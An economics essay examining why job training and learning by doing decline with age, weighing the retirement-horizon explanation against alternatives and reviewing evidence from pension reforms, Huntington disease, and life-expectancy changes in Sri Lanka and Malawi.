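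The horizon explanation fits learning by doing worst of all. Learning by doing declines gradually throughout working life, at every level of education. People lose no pay by learning this way, so a retirement that is still far off gives them no reason to do less of it. Yet 55–65 year-olds are 14 percentage points less likely to learn by doing than 25–34 year-olds with the same education and occupation, while the gap for training is only 7 points. If the horizon were the main cause, the gap should be larger for training, which takes time and money. Compulsory courses may keep the training gap small, but they can't explain why learning by doing declines so much.

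### Slower learning

If older people need more hours to learn the same thing, they will choose to learn less even with a long career ahead. The decline in learning with age should then depend on what they have to learn. It should be steep for unfamiliar material and slight for material that builds on what they already know, and postponing retirement should make little difference.

People become worse at solving unfamiliar problems as they age, but Zakrzewska notes that the evidence of older trainees scoring lower than younger ones after a course comes only from software training. An experienced electrician may struggle with a new design program but still learn a change in the wiring code faster than an apprentice.

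Basic skills also start to decline at about the age when training does. Hanushek and colleagues compared tests that the same German adults took in 2012 and 2015, and found that literacy peaked at about 41 and numeracy at about 46. The OECD's two survey rounds suggest something similar for people with the same education. Those who were 25–29 in 2012 lost 5% of their literacy score over the following decade, and those who were 50–54 lost 9%.

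These losses could be a result of learning less as well as a cause of it. Cleaners, machine operators and building workers lost 9% or more over the decade, while people in various professional and managerial jobs lost 4% or less. Ageing alone would not produce such a difference between jobs. People who read and calculate at work probably keep up these skills, and they also get more training.

### Higher pay

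If rising opportunity cost were the main reason for the decline, higher-paid people would train less than others their age, and training would fall fastest in jobs where pay rises most.

Better-paid workers train more. In the OECD data, 58% of the best-paid quarter of workers took part in job-related learning, compared with 34% of the worst-paid quarter, and the pattern holds among workers of the same education and age group. Graduates also keep training the longest, even though many of them hold highly skilled jobs, where rising pay should discourage training most. Managers aged 55–65 earn over 50% more than managers aged 25–34, while the difference is about 5% in elementary jobs such as cleaning.

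High earners may also gain more from each course, which could hide the effect of their higher opportunity cost. Workers often don't bear that cost directly. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* found that 74% of non-formal job-related learning takes place during paid working hours, so the firm loses the output unless it recovers the loss through lower wages. Rising opportunity cost may still reduce the hours a given person spends learning, as Fan and colleagues estimate, but it doesn't explain who stops taking courses.

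### Employers who choose whom to train

Employers pay at least some of the cost for about 65% of people who take non-formal job-related courses. The share of people who trained less than they wanted to falls from 28% at ages 25–34 to 17% at 55–65. That share would rise with age if firms offered fewer courses to older staff who still wanted them, so employers can't be the whole explanation for why older people train less. Still, people may stop wanting courses that nobody has offered them for years, and a survey would record this as a lack of interest.

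The time a firm has to recoup the cost of training gives it little reason to prefer a 25-year-old to a 50-year-old, because young workers change jobs more often. Zakrzewska reports that 17% of people under 30 change jobs each year, compared with 6% of 45–64 year-olds. If those rates stayed the same, a firm could expect a 25-year-old to stay for about six years, and a 50-year-old who will retire at 65 to stay for about ten. The actual difference is smaller, because the 25-year-old becomes less likely to leave with age.

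Prejudice would have a different effect, because a firm that thinks older people can't learn will train them less however long they plan to stay. There is some evidence of such beliefs. Employers expect applicants over 45 to be less willing to learn and to try new technologies. When researchers sent out applications with matching qualifications and experience, firms called back 50-year-olds less often than younger applicants. These findings are about hiring, though, and firms may judge their own staff more accurately than they judge applicants.

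To separate the effect of the worker's horizon from that of the firm's choices, researchers would need to compare courses that people choose and pay for themselves with courses that firms offer. If firms cause the decline in training, it should be much weaker for self-funded courses.

### Enough experience already

A new nurse learns something on almost every shift, while one who has spent twenty years on the same ward has seen most of what happens there. If this is why learning declines, the decline should depend on time in the job, regardless of age. A 50-year-old who has just changed jobs should learn about as much as a 25-year-old beginner, and a 35-year-old with ten years in one job should already be learning less.

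Zakrzewska found some support for this. People who have been with their employer longer are less likely to learn by doing, even when they have the same education and occupation and have moved around equally often within the firm. Older workers have usually been with their employer longer, so this could explain much of why they learn less by doing, including why the decline starts so early. It could also be that people who like to learn change jobs more often.

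The reasons people give for not training are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. In the 2022 Adult Education Survey, almost 80% of Europeans who had not trained said the main reason was that they didn't want to. According to Cedefop, 76% of adults who did not want to train felt no need to. A worker who has mastered the job and a worker who will retire next spring could both give that answer. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask why people see no need, or compare people who have done the same job for equally long but will retire at different ages.

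People may also be wrong about what they need. Zakrzewska mentions recent evidence that adults pass up training even when the returns far exceed the costs, and that older workers may be less confident that they can learn. Someone who underestimates the value of a course may turn it down even with twenty years left to use what it teaches.

### Barriers

Older people report fewer obstacles to training than younger people do, the opposite of what we would expect if high fees, lack of time or poor health kept them out of courses. In the OECD survey, 55–65 year-olds are 12 percentage points less likely than 25–34 year-olds to say that something stopped them from training. The gap is still 8 or 9 points after the OECD adjusts for differences such as education and pay. Among 55–65 year-olds, 7% trained less than they wanted to because work or family left them no time, compared with 15% of 35–44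 year-olds.

This comparison is flawed because only people who want to train can report that something stopped them. About half of all adults neither trained nor wanted to. The OECD suspects that some of them lost interest after years of unsuitable courses or exclusion from education, in which case the survey records a barrier as a preference.

Health is an exception to the general pattern. Among Europeans who wanted to train but didn't, 12% of 55–64 year-olds gave health or age as the main reason, compared with under 4% of 25–34 year-olds. But only about a tenth of all adults wanted to train and didn't. If that share is similar among 55–64 year-olds, health and age keep roughly one in a hundred of them from a course they want, far too few to explain the gap.

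Most of the decline therefore involves people who no longer want to train. A shorter horizon would have this effect because it leaves too little time for a course to be worthwhile, but so would long experience, slower learning or discouragement.

### Training and retirement ages across countries

Comparing countries with different retirement ages tests the effect of the horizon more directly. Zakrzewska found that the gap in non-formal learning between older and younger adults is larger in countries where people leave the labour market earlier, especially for women. In Poland, Slovakia and Austria, where women leave at 61 or 62 on average, women aged 55–65 take courses less than half as often as those aged 25–54. In Korea, where women leave at 67 on average, the gap between these age groups is only 11 percentage points.

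Some of this correlation arises simply because retired people rarely take courses. Where women leave work at 61, many of those aged 55–65 have already retired. Korea is also a poor example, because so few Koreans of any age train that the gap in percentage points has to be small. In relative terms, its gap is among the widest in the OECD data on job-related learning, with 55–65 year-olds only about a third as likely to take part as 25–34 year-olds. Pension reforms in the Netherlands and Italy, which Zakrzewska also cites, provide better evidence because they lengthened the careers of people already at work.

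## Natural experiments that moved the retirement age

Pension reforms come much closer than surveys to isolating the effect of the horizon. When a government raises the retirement age for everyone born after a certain date, people born just before and just after that date are nearly the same age and have similar schooling and ability, but the later-born group faces a longer career. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside change affects some people but not others who are otherwise similar. If the later-born group trains more, the longer horizon is the most likely reason.

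Economists have studied such reforms in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland. Training rose after each one, but by very different amounts, and not always among the people for whom Ben-Porath's model predicts an increase.

### Germany ends retirement at 60 for women

German women could once draw a pension from the age of 60 if they had paid contributions for at least 15 years, ten of them after turning 40. A reform announced in late 1997 ended this for women born after 1951, who had to wait until 63. Most governments phase in such changes month by month, so a three-year difference between women born a day apart is unusual. The women who lost the option were in their mid-forties when the reform was announced, so they had plenty of time to adjust.

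Gohl, Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Working life and human capital investment*, compared employed women born in 1951 and 1952. They used data from 2005 to 2012, when the women were in their fifties, from the Microcensus, a compulsory annual survey of 1% of German households. The sample has about 28,500 answers to a question about job-related training in the previous twelve months, such as courses in computing or management.

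Simply comparing ages in the same survey can be misleading. More than 25% of employed women aged 30 had trained in the previous year, compared with about 10% of those aged 60. Yet participation among women born in 1951 and 1952 barely fell between the ages of 53 and 59. Either much of the gap between ages is a gap between generations, or training was becoming more common, which hid a decline as these women got older. Measured participation also depends on the questions a survey asks. In the OECD's survey, 34.9% of Germans aged 55 to 65 had taken part in non-formal learning, according to Euronews (2025).

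To estimate the reform's effect, Gohl and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to participation by month of birth for women born in 1951 and women born in 1952, then measured the gap between the lines at 1 January 1952. The published version, *Working life and human capital investment* (Fürstenau, Gohl and colleagues, 2023), reports a gap of 4.4 percentage points, a 28.8% rise in participation.

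The size of the effect is less certain than that figure suggests. Average participation was 15.4% among women born in 1951 and a little over 16.5% among those born in 1952, which is a much smaller difference than that figure. In the working paper, straight trend lines fitted to all twelve birth months on each side of the cutoff give a gap of 1.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from zero, while curved lines give 3.5 or 5 points. Most of the estimates lie between 2.5 and 5 points.

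Two checks suggest that the reform caused the jump. When Gohl and colleagues moved the cutoff a year earlier or later, to dates when the pension rules didn't change, they found no significant gap, so it is unlikely that women born in January simply differ from those born in December. When they left out women born in the month on either side of the real cutoff, the estimates shrank to between 1.3 and 3.3 points, but most remained significant.

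The reform had no detectable effect on courses taken for private reasons, such as music, cooking or art. The horizon account predicts this, because a 62-year-old can enjoy painting whether or not she has retired. If women born in 1952 had simply been keener on learning, they would probably have taken more of these courses too. However, if few women take such courses, even a large proportional increase would be hard to detect.

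The reform may have slightly changed who was in the sample, since the study covers only women in work. In some specifications, women born in 1952 were also 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to have a job before the age of 60. But even if these additional workers trained twice as much as the others, they would raise average training participation by less than a percentage point.

### Graduates responded most

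Nearly all of the measured increase came from graduates. In the working paper's main estimate, the reform raised their participation by about 13 percentage points, from 31.7%. The corresponding estimate for other women is about 1 point, from 11.7%, and is not statistically significant.

Other women may still have responded. The upper limit of their estimate is almost 4 points, which would be a rise of about 30%, proportionally as large as the average effect. The estimate for graduates is also imprecise, with a lower limit of about 5 points.

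Gohl and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same reform, in which employment at ages 60 to 62 rose by similar amounts among highly educated women (9.5%) and others (8.2%), so a longer delay in retirement doesn't explain graduates' stronger response. In an earlier version of the paper, Gohl, Haan and colleagues (2020) suggested that education makes later training more productive, so an extra year of work adds more to the value of a course for a graduate. But graduates also lose more pay while they study, and they already train a lot, so further courses may teach them less. The theory therefore allows the effect to be larger or smaller for graduates. Under Ben-Porath's neutrality assumption, a given increase in the horizon would raise everyone's learning by the same percentage.

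### Did the women who trained more also work longer?

Gohl and colleagues repeated the analysis with a household panel, which follows the same people for many years. The panel included only 431 women who met the conditions for the old pension, and it recorded only courses they were taking when surveyed, so participation rates were low. Participation fell from 2.7% before the reform to 0.5% afterwards among women who could still retire at 60, and from 2.0% to 1.0% among those who could not. Both groups cut back as they got older, but the women with the longer horizon cut back less. After allowing for age and fixed differences between individuals, the estimated effect is about 2 percentage points and only weakly significant.

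The economists also used the panel to check whether the women who trained more were the ones who went on working after 60. Training can itself encourage people to stay in work, so comparing late retirers with early ones would not answer this. The economists therefore used the reform as an instrumental variable, which means they considered only the additional work after 60 that the reform had caused.

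The reform raised the share of women working after 60 by about 15 percentage points, and the estimates suggest that these women had trained more often in the years before. But the evidence is weak. If working longer had no effect on training, chance would still produce an estimate this large in about one of every six to eight samples. The method also assumes that the reform affected training only by keeping women in work. That assumption would fail if, for example, some women took courses because they feared losing their jobs at 61 and having no pension.

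### The Netherlands

The Dutch government ended early-retirement tax breaks for everyone born after 1949, and the public-sector pension fund introduced a less generous scheme in January 2006. Men born in 1949 who had worked in the public sector for long enough could still retire at 62 years and 3 months on 70% of their pay. An average man born in 1950 would get 64% at that age and would have to work 13 months longer to get 70%.

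Montizaan, Cörvers and de Grip (2008), in *The effects of pension rights and retirement age on training participation*, surveyed about 7,000 of these men a year after the change. Those born in 1950 expected to retire about ten months later than those born in 1949, and the expected retirement age jumped at the cutoff, so the men had evidently understood the new rules. In 2006, 57% of the younger group had taken a course useful for their job, compared with 54% of the older group. The estimated effect is 3.2 percentage points.

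The increase was concentrated among men who spent more than 48 hours on courses during the year. About 19% of the older group did so, and the reform raised this share by 2 to 3 percentage points but had no detectable effect on smaller amounts of training. Ten more months of work make little difference to whether a short refresher course is worth taking, because its benefits quickly exceed the money and time spent on it. In a presentation of the results, Montizaan (2008) reported that hours of training rose as well as participation.

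Among men born within six months of the cutoff, the estimate is similar, at 2.6 points, but that sample is too small to rule out no effect. The men born in 1950 were also a year younger on average than the comparison group. This probably matters little, because participation in the German survey differs by only about half a point per year of age.

A more serious problem is that the reform both lengthened the younger men's careers and made them poorer. Some may have taken courses in the hope of a promotion that would make up for the smaller pension. Controlling for additional private saving did not change the results, but this check can't rule out that explanation.

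In the published version, Montizaan, Cörvers and de Grip (2010) found the effect only in large organisations.

### Two rounds of reform in Italy

Until 1995, Italian men in the private sector could retire after 35 years of contributions, so someone who started work at 15 could retire at 50. Reforms introduced a minimum age of 52 in 1996 and raised it to 57 by 2002. In *The Side Effect of Pension Reforms on Training*, Brunello and Comi (2013) compared men born between 1942 and 1944, whom the reforms did not affect, with men born between 1945 and 1950. They estimated that each year added to the minimum age raised training participation by 6.9 to 10.7%.

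Only about 2% of the men trained in a given year, so this amounts to one or two more trainees per thousand men. The sample has just 347 men. In the much larger Italian Labour Force Survey, which asks only about training in the previous four weeks, Brunello and Comi found an increase of 4.5% per added year.

There was no sharp cutoff like the German one. The younger men reached their fifties later, when training may have been more common for other reasons, and the method cannot fully separate the effect of the pension rules from such trends. Training subsidies, for instance, began in 1994, and controlling for them lowers the estimate from 10.7% to 6.9%. The subsidies had no detectable effect on these men, although an earlier study that included younger workers found that they increased training. One possible reason for the difference is that even a subsidized course is a poor investment for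 someone about to retire.

Italy tightened its retirement rules again in December 2011, during the sovereign debt crisis. The new law took effect ten days after approval, so people had little time to prepare. Chinetti (2022), in *Late-in-life investments in human capital*, calculated how much later each person in a large survey could retire as a result. The delays ranged from two to seven years, depending on age, sex, sector and past contributions, and averaged more than four and a half years. Chinetti checked whether training rose more among people who faced longer delays.

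Participation in training rose by 0.7 percentage points, or 1.7%, for each year that retirement was delayed. At that rate, the average delay would increase participation by about 3 points. Men accounted for most of the effect. Women faced longer delays on average, but among them only married women trained significantly more. Chinetti also compared many other groups, so a few of the apparent differences are likely to be due to chance.

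### Switzerland

Bauer and Eichenberger (2017), in *Endogenous aging*, studied an increase in the Swiss retirement age and found that older workers trained more, were more involved in their jobs, got more support from colleagues and spent less time on leisure. The horizon account applies to colleagues too, since it makes more sense to show someone a new system if they will be around to use it.

A second Swiss study examined a reform that let construction workers retire at 60 instead of 65. *Worsening Workers' Health by Lowering Retirement Age* (Eichenberger and Bauer, 2018) compares them with other manual workers. Among construction workers aged 56 to 60, the reform raised sickness absence from 3.2% to 5.6% and the share with health problems from 9% to 12.7%. Eichenberger and Bauer argue that workers and employers had less reason to look after workers' health once retirement was closer. This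 fits Becker's definition of human capital, which includes health, but the evidence is indirect. Men close to retirement may also have become more willing to call in sick.

### How large the effects are

The table compares the four reforms whose effects have been estimated in size. The German and Dutch figures are the total effect divided by the number of years added. For the Netherlands, the added time is the ten months by which men expected to postpone retirement.

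| Reform | Participation without the reform | Rise per added year, in % | Rise per added year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1999 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Netherlands, 2006 | 54% | 7% | 3.8 |
| Italy, 1996–2002 | 2% | 7–11% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Italy, 2011 | 41% | 1.7% | 0.7 |

Three of the reforms have similar effects in percentage terms, but the similarity means less than it seems to, because the starting rates differ so much that the effects vary more than tenfold in percentage points. The surveys also define training differently, and not everyone works a year longer when the minimum retirement age rises by a year.

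All of the studies report a positive overall effect. This agreement also calls for some caution, because researchers are less likely to write up a finding of no effect, and journals are less likely to publish it.

### The German estimate beside the model

A German woman of 50 who planned to retire at 60 but now has to work until 63 has 13 years left instead of 10. With interest and depreciation at 8% a year, as before, Ben-Porath's formula implies that this raises the value of a unit of skill by about 17%. She should therefore learn 17% more if β₁ + β₂ is 0.5, and 90% more if it is 0.8. The estimate of 28.8% is between these, closer to 17%.

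This agreement doesn't mean much, because the prediction depends heavily on the women's ages and when they expected to stop working. The women in the Microcensus sample were 56 on average, so they had about four years of work left under the old rules and seven under the new ones. But many would have worked past 60 anyway, and others stopped at 60 despite the reform. The last row of the table shows a woman of 56 who planned to stop at 60 and now thinks there is a 15% chance that she will work until 63.

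| Change in the time left | Value of a unit of skill | Learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.5 | Learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 13 years | +17% | +17% | +90% |
| From 4 to 7 years | +57% | +57% | six times as much |
| 4 years, plus a 15% chance of 3 more | +8.5% | +8.5% | +39% |

Predictions that range from an 8.5% increase to a sixfold one are compatible with almost any positive result. The German study is good evidence that a longer horizon increases training, but it doesn't show which version of the model is right.

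The estimate also measures participation rather than how much people learn. In the model, everyone learns a little more when the horizon grows, but participation rises only when someone who would otherwise have taken no course takes one.

How much participation rises therefore depends on how many women were already close to taking a course. Suppose 15 women in 100 would train without the reform and 60 would never consider it. The reform can then raise participation only among the remaining 25. If most of them were almost persuaded before the reform, a slightly longer horizon will raise participation sharply, even if the additional courses are short and teach little.

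The other studies show that the total amount of training can grow by more or less than participation. In the Dutch public sector, the increase came from men who trained for more than 48 hours, so total training probably grew by a larger percentage than participation. Brunello and Comi found that Italian courses became slightly shorter as more men took them, so total training there grew by a slightly smaller percentage than participation.

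The German result is compatible with Fan and colleagues' prediction that raising the American retirement age by two years would increase men's lifetime investment by less than 1%. People do most of their learning decades before they retire, so even a large percentage increase in their fifties adds little to the lifetime total.

### Workers or their employers

A later retirement age gives employers as well as workers more time to benefit from training. Gohl and colleagues noted in the 2020 version that the German data don't show who suggested the training or who paid for it. The reform may have worked by changing firms' decisions, with the women accepting the training they were offered.

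The results by employer size are only weak evidence of whether employers or workers responded to the reforms. In Germany, the estimates were slightly higher in firms with fewer than 50 employees, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Dutch effect appeared only in large organisations, which often have training departments and a wide choice of courses. Employers there may have responded to the reform themselves, or they may have made it easier for men who wanted to train.

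The strongest evidence that workers respond to a later retirement age comes from Italy's 2011 reform. Self-employed people, who have no employer to decide for them, increased their participation in training by 1.5 percentage points for each year added to the retirement age. Chinetti found no significant change among public or private sector employees, although participation did rise in firms with fewer than ten workers. The probability that an employer sponsored the training fell by 0.8 percentage points per added year, so employers don't seem to have driven the increase. However, people did not become significantly more likely to pay for courses themselves.

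German employers did react to the 1999 reform in other ways. *Retirement Age Reforms and Worker Substitutability* (2025), a study from Germany's Institute for Employment Research, found that firms became better able to keep older women who were hard to replace. The women could no longer draw a pension at 60, so firms could also offer them lower wages, often through partial retirement. This gives firms a stronger reason to train these women but may weaken the women's incentive to train, since they would expect to receive less of the benefit from it. The study examined employment and pay, and did not test whether firms trained the women more.

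### People further from retirement

The effect also appears among people who are not about to retire. In the German household panel, it was about 2.6 points among women up to age 55 and 1.7 points among those aged 55 to 59, though these estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ. Brunello and Comi found that each added year raised participation by 12.8% among men in their forties and 10.6% among those aged 50 to 56, but this difference was not significant either.

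The pattern is clearer in Chinetti's study. The next table compares the results with the model's prediction for someone who would otherwise retire at 65 and now has to work one more year.

| Age | Predicted rise in learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.5 | Predicted rise if β₁ + β₂ = 0.8 | Estimated rise in participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1.8% | 7% | 3.6% (ages 40–47) |
| 52 | 4.2% | 18% | 1.9% (ages 48–56) |
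| 60 | 16% | 79% | not significant (ages 57–64) |

Ben-Porath's formula implies that the effect should be largest among the oldest workers, since an added year matters most when few are left. Yet Chinetti, and Gohl and colleagues, both say that an effect confined to these workers would have been a problem for the theory. The Italian estimates show the opposite of the pattern the formula implies.

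There are several possible explanations. A large course may not be worth taking with either five or six years left, so one more year would change nothing. Employers may overlook people of 60 whatever the pension rules. Chinetti also excluded everyone who already qualified for a pension, so the oldest group contains unusually many people with short or interrupted careers. Or people may respond to a reform less because they recalculate the value of each course than because they realise they will have to stay employable for longer than they thought. That response would be strongest among those who still have time to change direction.

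None of these studies covers people under 40, and a pension reform would be a poor way to test the theory on them. Three more years of work raise predicted learning by only 1 to 4% for someone who already has 40 years left, which is too little to detect even in a sample as large as the German one. A useful test on young people needs a much bigger change in the horizon, such as finding out that they carry the gene for Huntington disease.

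## Natural experiments in length of life

Huntington disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement and, later, their ability to think. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. There is no cure. Anyone with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it develops the disease unless they die of something else first. Since 1993, people have been able to find out for certain from a genetic test whether they carry it.

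Siblings in such a family are born with the same risk, and which of them has the shorter horizon is random. A 25-year-old carrier without symptoms can expect to live to about 60 and stay healthy until about 45, while a non-carrier can expect to live to 79. This difference is larger than any pension reform produces, and people can learn whether they are carriers while they are still choosing their education.

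### Carriers and non-carriers

*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) uses data from 44 research sites to compare 114 carriers of the Huntington's disease mutation with 36 non-carriers. All had taken the genetic test before the age of 30, and the two groups were similar in age, sex and race. The comparison excludes anyone whose symptoms began before 35. Among carriers, 36% had completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 66% of non-carriers, and carriers had a year less schooling on average. The gap in degrees was about as large between members of the same family, though less precisely estimated.

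Only 5 to 10% of people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, and those who do may react more strongly to the result than others would. Oster and colleagues therefore also compared people by the age their symptoms began. The table shows how those with early symptoms differed from people at risk who had no symptoms by age 30. All of them had finished high school.

| Symptoms began at | Healthy until about | Expected age at death | Started college | Completed a degree |
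|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 25 | 41 | 14 points less often | 33 points less often |
| 25–30 | 31 | 48 | about as often | 14 points less often |

Training at work followed a similar pattern. People whose symptoms began between 20 and 30 were 27 percentage points less likely to have ever trained for a promotion than people with no symptoms by 40. For those whose symptoms began in their thirties, the difference was 12.5 points. The sample of 235 people is too small to show that the two estimates differ from each other.

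About 10% of the people with the earliest symptoms still finished college, although they had almost no time to profit from it. Their predicted rate of training for promotion was zero. Some people presumably study partly because they enjoy it, which is less likely to be true of training for promotion.

### Why the college estimate rose from 0.4 to 1.0

In 2012, Oster and colleagues estimated that a 10% fall in healthy life expectancy lowers a person's chance of completing college by about 4% of its original level, an elasticity of about 0.4. For job training, the elasticity was 1.4. The published version, *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013), gives an elasticity of around 1.0 for college attendance.

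The switch from completion to attendance can't explain the increase on its own. In the 2012 data, early symptoms reduced college entry much less than they reduced completion, so the elasticity for attendance should have been lower.

The more likely reason is that the comparison or the measure of life expectancy changed. The working paper's estimate of 0.4 came from comparing people by when their symptoms began. Comparing them by test result in the same paper gave 0.89 for completion, already close to the later figure.

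The estimated elasticity also depends heavily on whether researchers count all remaining years or only healthy ones. At 25, a carrier without symptoms has about 35% fewer years left to live than a non-carrier, and 63% fewer healthy years. Dividing the gap in degrees between the tested groups by the loss in total remaining years gives an elasticity of about 1.3, while dividing it by the loss in healthy years gives about 0.7.

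Even the higher estimates leave most differences in education unexplained. Using the elasticity of 0.4, Oster and colleagues calculated that longer lives account for about 2% of the rise in the share of Americans with a college degree between 1960 and 2010. Differences in life expectancy account for about 9% of the average gap in college enrolment between two countries. The elasticity based on test results would roughly double these shares.

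### Could the illness itself reduce learning?

Huntington disease eventually damages memory and reasoning, so people with early symptoms might leave college because they can no longer keep up. Oster and colleagues checked this with two tests of mental ability. Scores barely declined in the first few years after symptoms appeared, while control of movement got much worse. Early symptoms also had no detectable effect on other job training, such as courses an employer requires, though the estimate is imprecise.

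The comparison by test result is less vulnerable to this problem, because the carriers had no symptoms when they made their choices. Caring for a sick parent can't explain the gap between carriers and non-carriers either, since both groups have a parent with the disease.

Bad news could also make people too depressed to study. About the same share of people reported some depression among those with the disease (49.7%) as in a control group that had never been at risk (50%). Reports of depression rose in the year symptoms first appeared and returned to their earlier level by the next year. These figures weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because a year of depression at 20 could still end someone's studies.

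The size of the response also suggests that more than payback time is involved. Oster and colleagues calculated that a college degree, compared with a high-school diploma, adds about $330,000 to a non-carrier's discounted lifetime earnings and $267,000 to those of a carrier whose symptoms begin late. The carrier's gain is about a fifth smaller, but carriers' degree completion rate was almost half lower, at 36% compared with 66% for non-carriers. College costs both groups the same, so the carrier's gain after costs is smaller by more than a fifth. Even so, some carriers may have left college because they wanted to spend their healthy years on something else.

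### The horizon people believe in

People whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 already had a short life ahead of them at 18, but few knew it, and they entered college about as often as everyone else. People who took the test between 35 and 45 had similar levels of education whatever the result, because they had finished studying long before. People seem to invest less in learning only once they know their horizon is short.

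Many people at risk avoid finding out whether they carry the mutation. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) followed 1,001 at-risk people who were untested when they joined a study in the United States and Canada. Clinicians regularly examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them what they concluded. Untested people whom the clinicians were at least 99% sure had the disease estimated their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them thought they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

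People behaved more optimistically than if they had simply never revised the 50% risk they started with, although that could explain their estimate of 52%. People who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to have retired as people of the same age and sex who knew they were not. Someone who thinks the odds are even should fall somewhere in between, but untested people retired at the same rate as known non-carriers, even when their symptoms implied a risk of 90% or more. Oster and colleagues found the same pattern in decisions about marriage and children.

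They explain it with a model in which people get pleasure from looking forward to a healthy future, and so prefer to believe in one. That belief may lead to bad choices later, but a test would take the pleasure away immediately. People become more willing to take the test as their symptoms get worse, because acting as if they were healthy then becomes a worse mistake.

If untested people also studied as if they were healthy, they should complete as much education as known non-carriers. In the 2012 data, they completed only about as much as known carriers. Oster and colleagues attribute this to differences between people who take the test and people who don't. Those who took it between the ages of 35 and 45 were 14 to 21 percentage points more likely to have a degree than untested people, although the result came too late to affect their studies.

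If the younger test-takers were equally inclined to study, the test result mainly affected the carriers. They were 3 percentage points less likely to have a degree than untested people, which is 17 to 24 points below what we would expect. Non-carriers were 27 points more likely to have one, which is 6 to 13 points above what we would expect. If most people had been acting as if they were healthy, we would expect bad news to change behaviour more than good news, as it seems to have done here, but the samples are too small to be confident of this.

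### Safer childbirth in Sri Lanka

In 1946, 1.8% of births in Sri Lanka ended in the mother's death. Women had five children on average, so a girl had about a 9% chance of dying in childbirth. By 1953 the rate had fallen to 0.5%, thanks to free ambulances, more midwives and health centres, new drugs, and a campaign against malaria, which makes childbirth more dangerous.

This gave girls a longer horizon without making them healthier at school. Other medical advances, such as hookworm treatment, help children attend school and concentrate, so they can raise education even if nobody considers how many years they will have to use it.

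Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, compared changes in girls' and boys' education across 19 districts. If a longer horizon increases investment in learning, girls' education should have risen most relative to boys' where maternal deaths fell most. Comparing girls with boys in the same district removes the effect of anything that helped both equally, such as a new school.

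Safer childbirth added 1.5 years, or 4.1%, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before 65. Among girls aged 5 to 19 in 1953, it raised literacy by about 1.1 percentage points, from 44%. That increase accounts for a third of their progress in catching up with boys. Safer childbirth also added 0.17 years of schooling, or 4%. These results imply that the elasticity with respect to life expectancy is 0.6 for literacy and 1.0 for years of schooling.

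Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found no such effect among people aged 25 to 44 in 1953, who had left school before childbirth became safer. They also considered whether girls did better because fewer had lost their mothers. Even if no girl without a mother ever learned to read, this would explain only half a percentage point of the increase in literacy.

The estimates are less secure than these checks suggest. If safer childbirth had no effect on literacy, chance would still produce an estimate this large about once in 17 samples. The schooling figure comes from the 1971 census, where 23% of records lack schooling data, and the effect appears only after a statistical correction for the missing answers.

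Nobody asked Sri Lankan parents how long they expected their daughters to live, so the study's conclusion depends on the assumption that parents noticed childbirth becoming safer. That seems likely because death in childbirth is so visible. The birth rate also rose by about 4% as the danger fell, which suggests that women knew about the change.

The fall in maternal deaths was equivalent to cutting a constant risk of death from 1.10% to 0.93% a year. In Ben-Porath's formula, with interest and depreciation at 8% as before, this would raise the value of a unit of skill by only about 2%. A 4% increase in schooling is a fairly strong response, but the formula includes only earnings. Schooling may also have helped these girls marry better-educated men and raise healthier children, and they had to survive childbirth to enjoy those benefits too.

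### HIV treatment in Malawi

Antiretroviral drugs keep people with HIV alive for much longer. Malawi, where the epidemic was particularly severe, began to provide them free in 2003, according to the American Economic Association. Treatment reached some areas earlier than others, so Baranov and Kohler (2017), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, could compare changes in areas that had it with changes in areas that did not have it yet. They found that families with access to treatment saved more and spent more on their children's education.

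An earlier version of *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* reports that people without HIV responded most to the availability of AIDS drugs. The drugs could not have improved these people's health, but gave them less reason to fear dying of AIDS later. The economists found that people's own estimates of their risk of dying explained the results, and that better health and less time caring for sick relatives did not. This supports the idea that beliefs about the horizon guide investment.

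The Malawian evidence is further from Ben-Porath's model than the Huntington study is, because the parents were investing in their children's skills and not their own. They may have expected their children to live longer and earn more. They may also have expected to live long enough themselves for their grown children to support them.

### Longer lives with fewer hours of work

Economists have often used Ben-Porath's model to explain why schooling expanded so much as people began to live longer. Hazan (2009), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply*, objected that a longer life makes work skills more valuable only if people work more hours over their lifetime. Life expectancy rose across generations of American men born between 1840 and 1970, but their lifetime working hours did not.

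In an earlier draft, *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input* (2007), Hazan estimated that a 20-year-old man born in 1840 could expect to work more than 117,000 hours, while one born in 1920 could expect to work fewer than 90,000. The working week had shrunk from about 60 hours to 40, and men were retiring earlier. Over roughly the same generations, the share of 17-year-olds who graduated from high school rose from 2% to nearly 45%.

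In Hazan's version of the model, an hour of study costs an hour's pay and raises pay by a small percentage in every hour worked afterwards. People should therefore stop studying when another hour would add less to their future pay than it costs. Each hour of study raises pay by less than the one before, so people will study longer only if they have more hours of work ahead. If those hours fell, a longer payback period cannot explain why schooling rose.

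Hazan argues that longer lives only partly made up for shorter working weeks and earlier retirement, and that something else must therefore have caused the expansion of schooling. He does not deny that a longer life encourages education when working hours stay the same.

In *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, Cervellati and Sunde (2013) replied that longer lives can increase schooling even if lifetime working hours don't rise, and that a rise in hours would not guarantee more schooling. In their model, the chance of surviving the working years matters most. Fewer adults now die before old age, so a young person who gives up a year's pay to study is much more likely to be alive at 40 or 50 to benefit from it.

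This can happen, for example, if people in one generation work long hours but many die young, while people in a later generation work shorter hours and retire earlier, but nearly all live to retirement.

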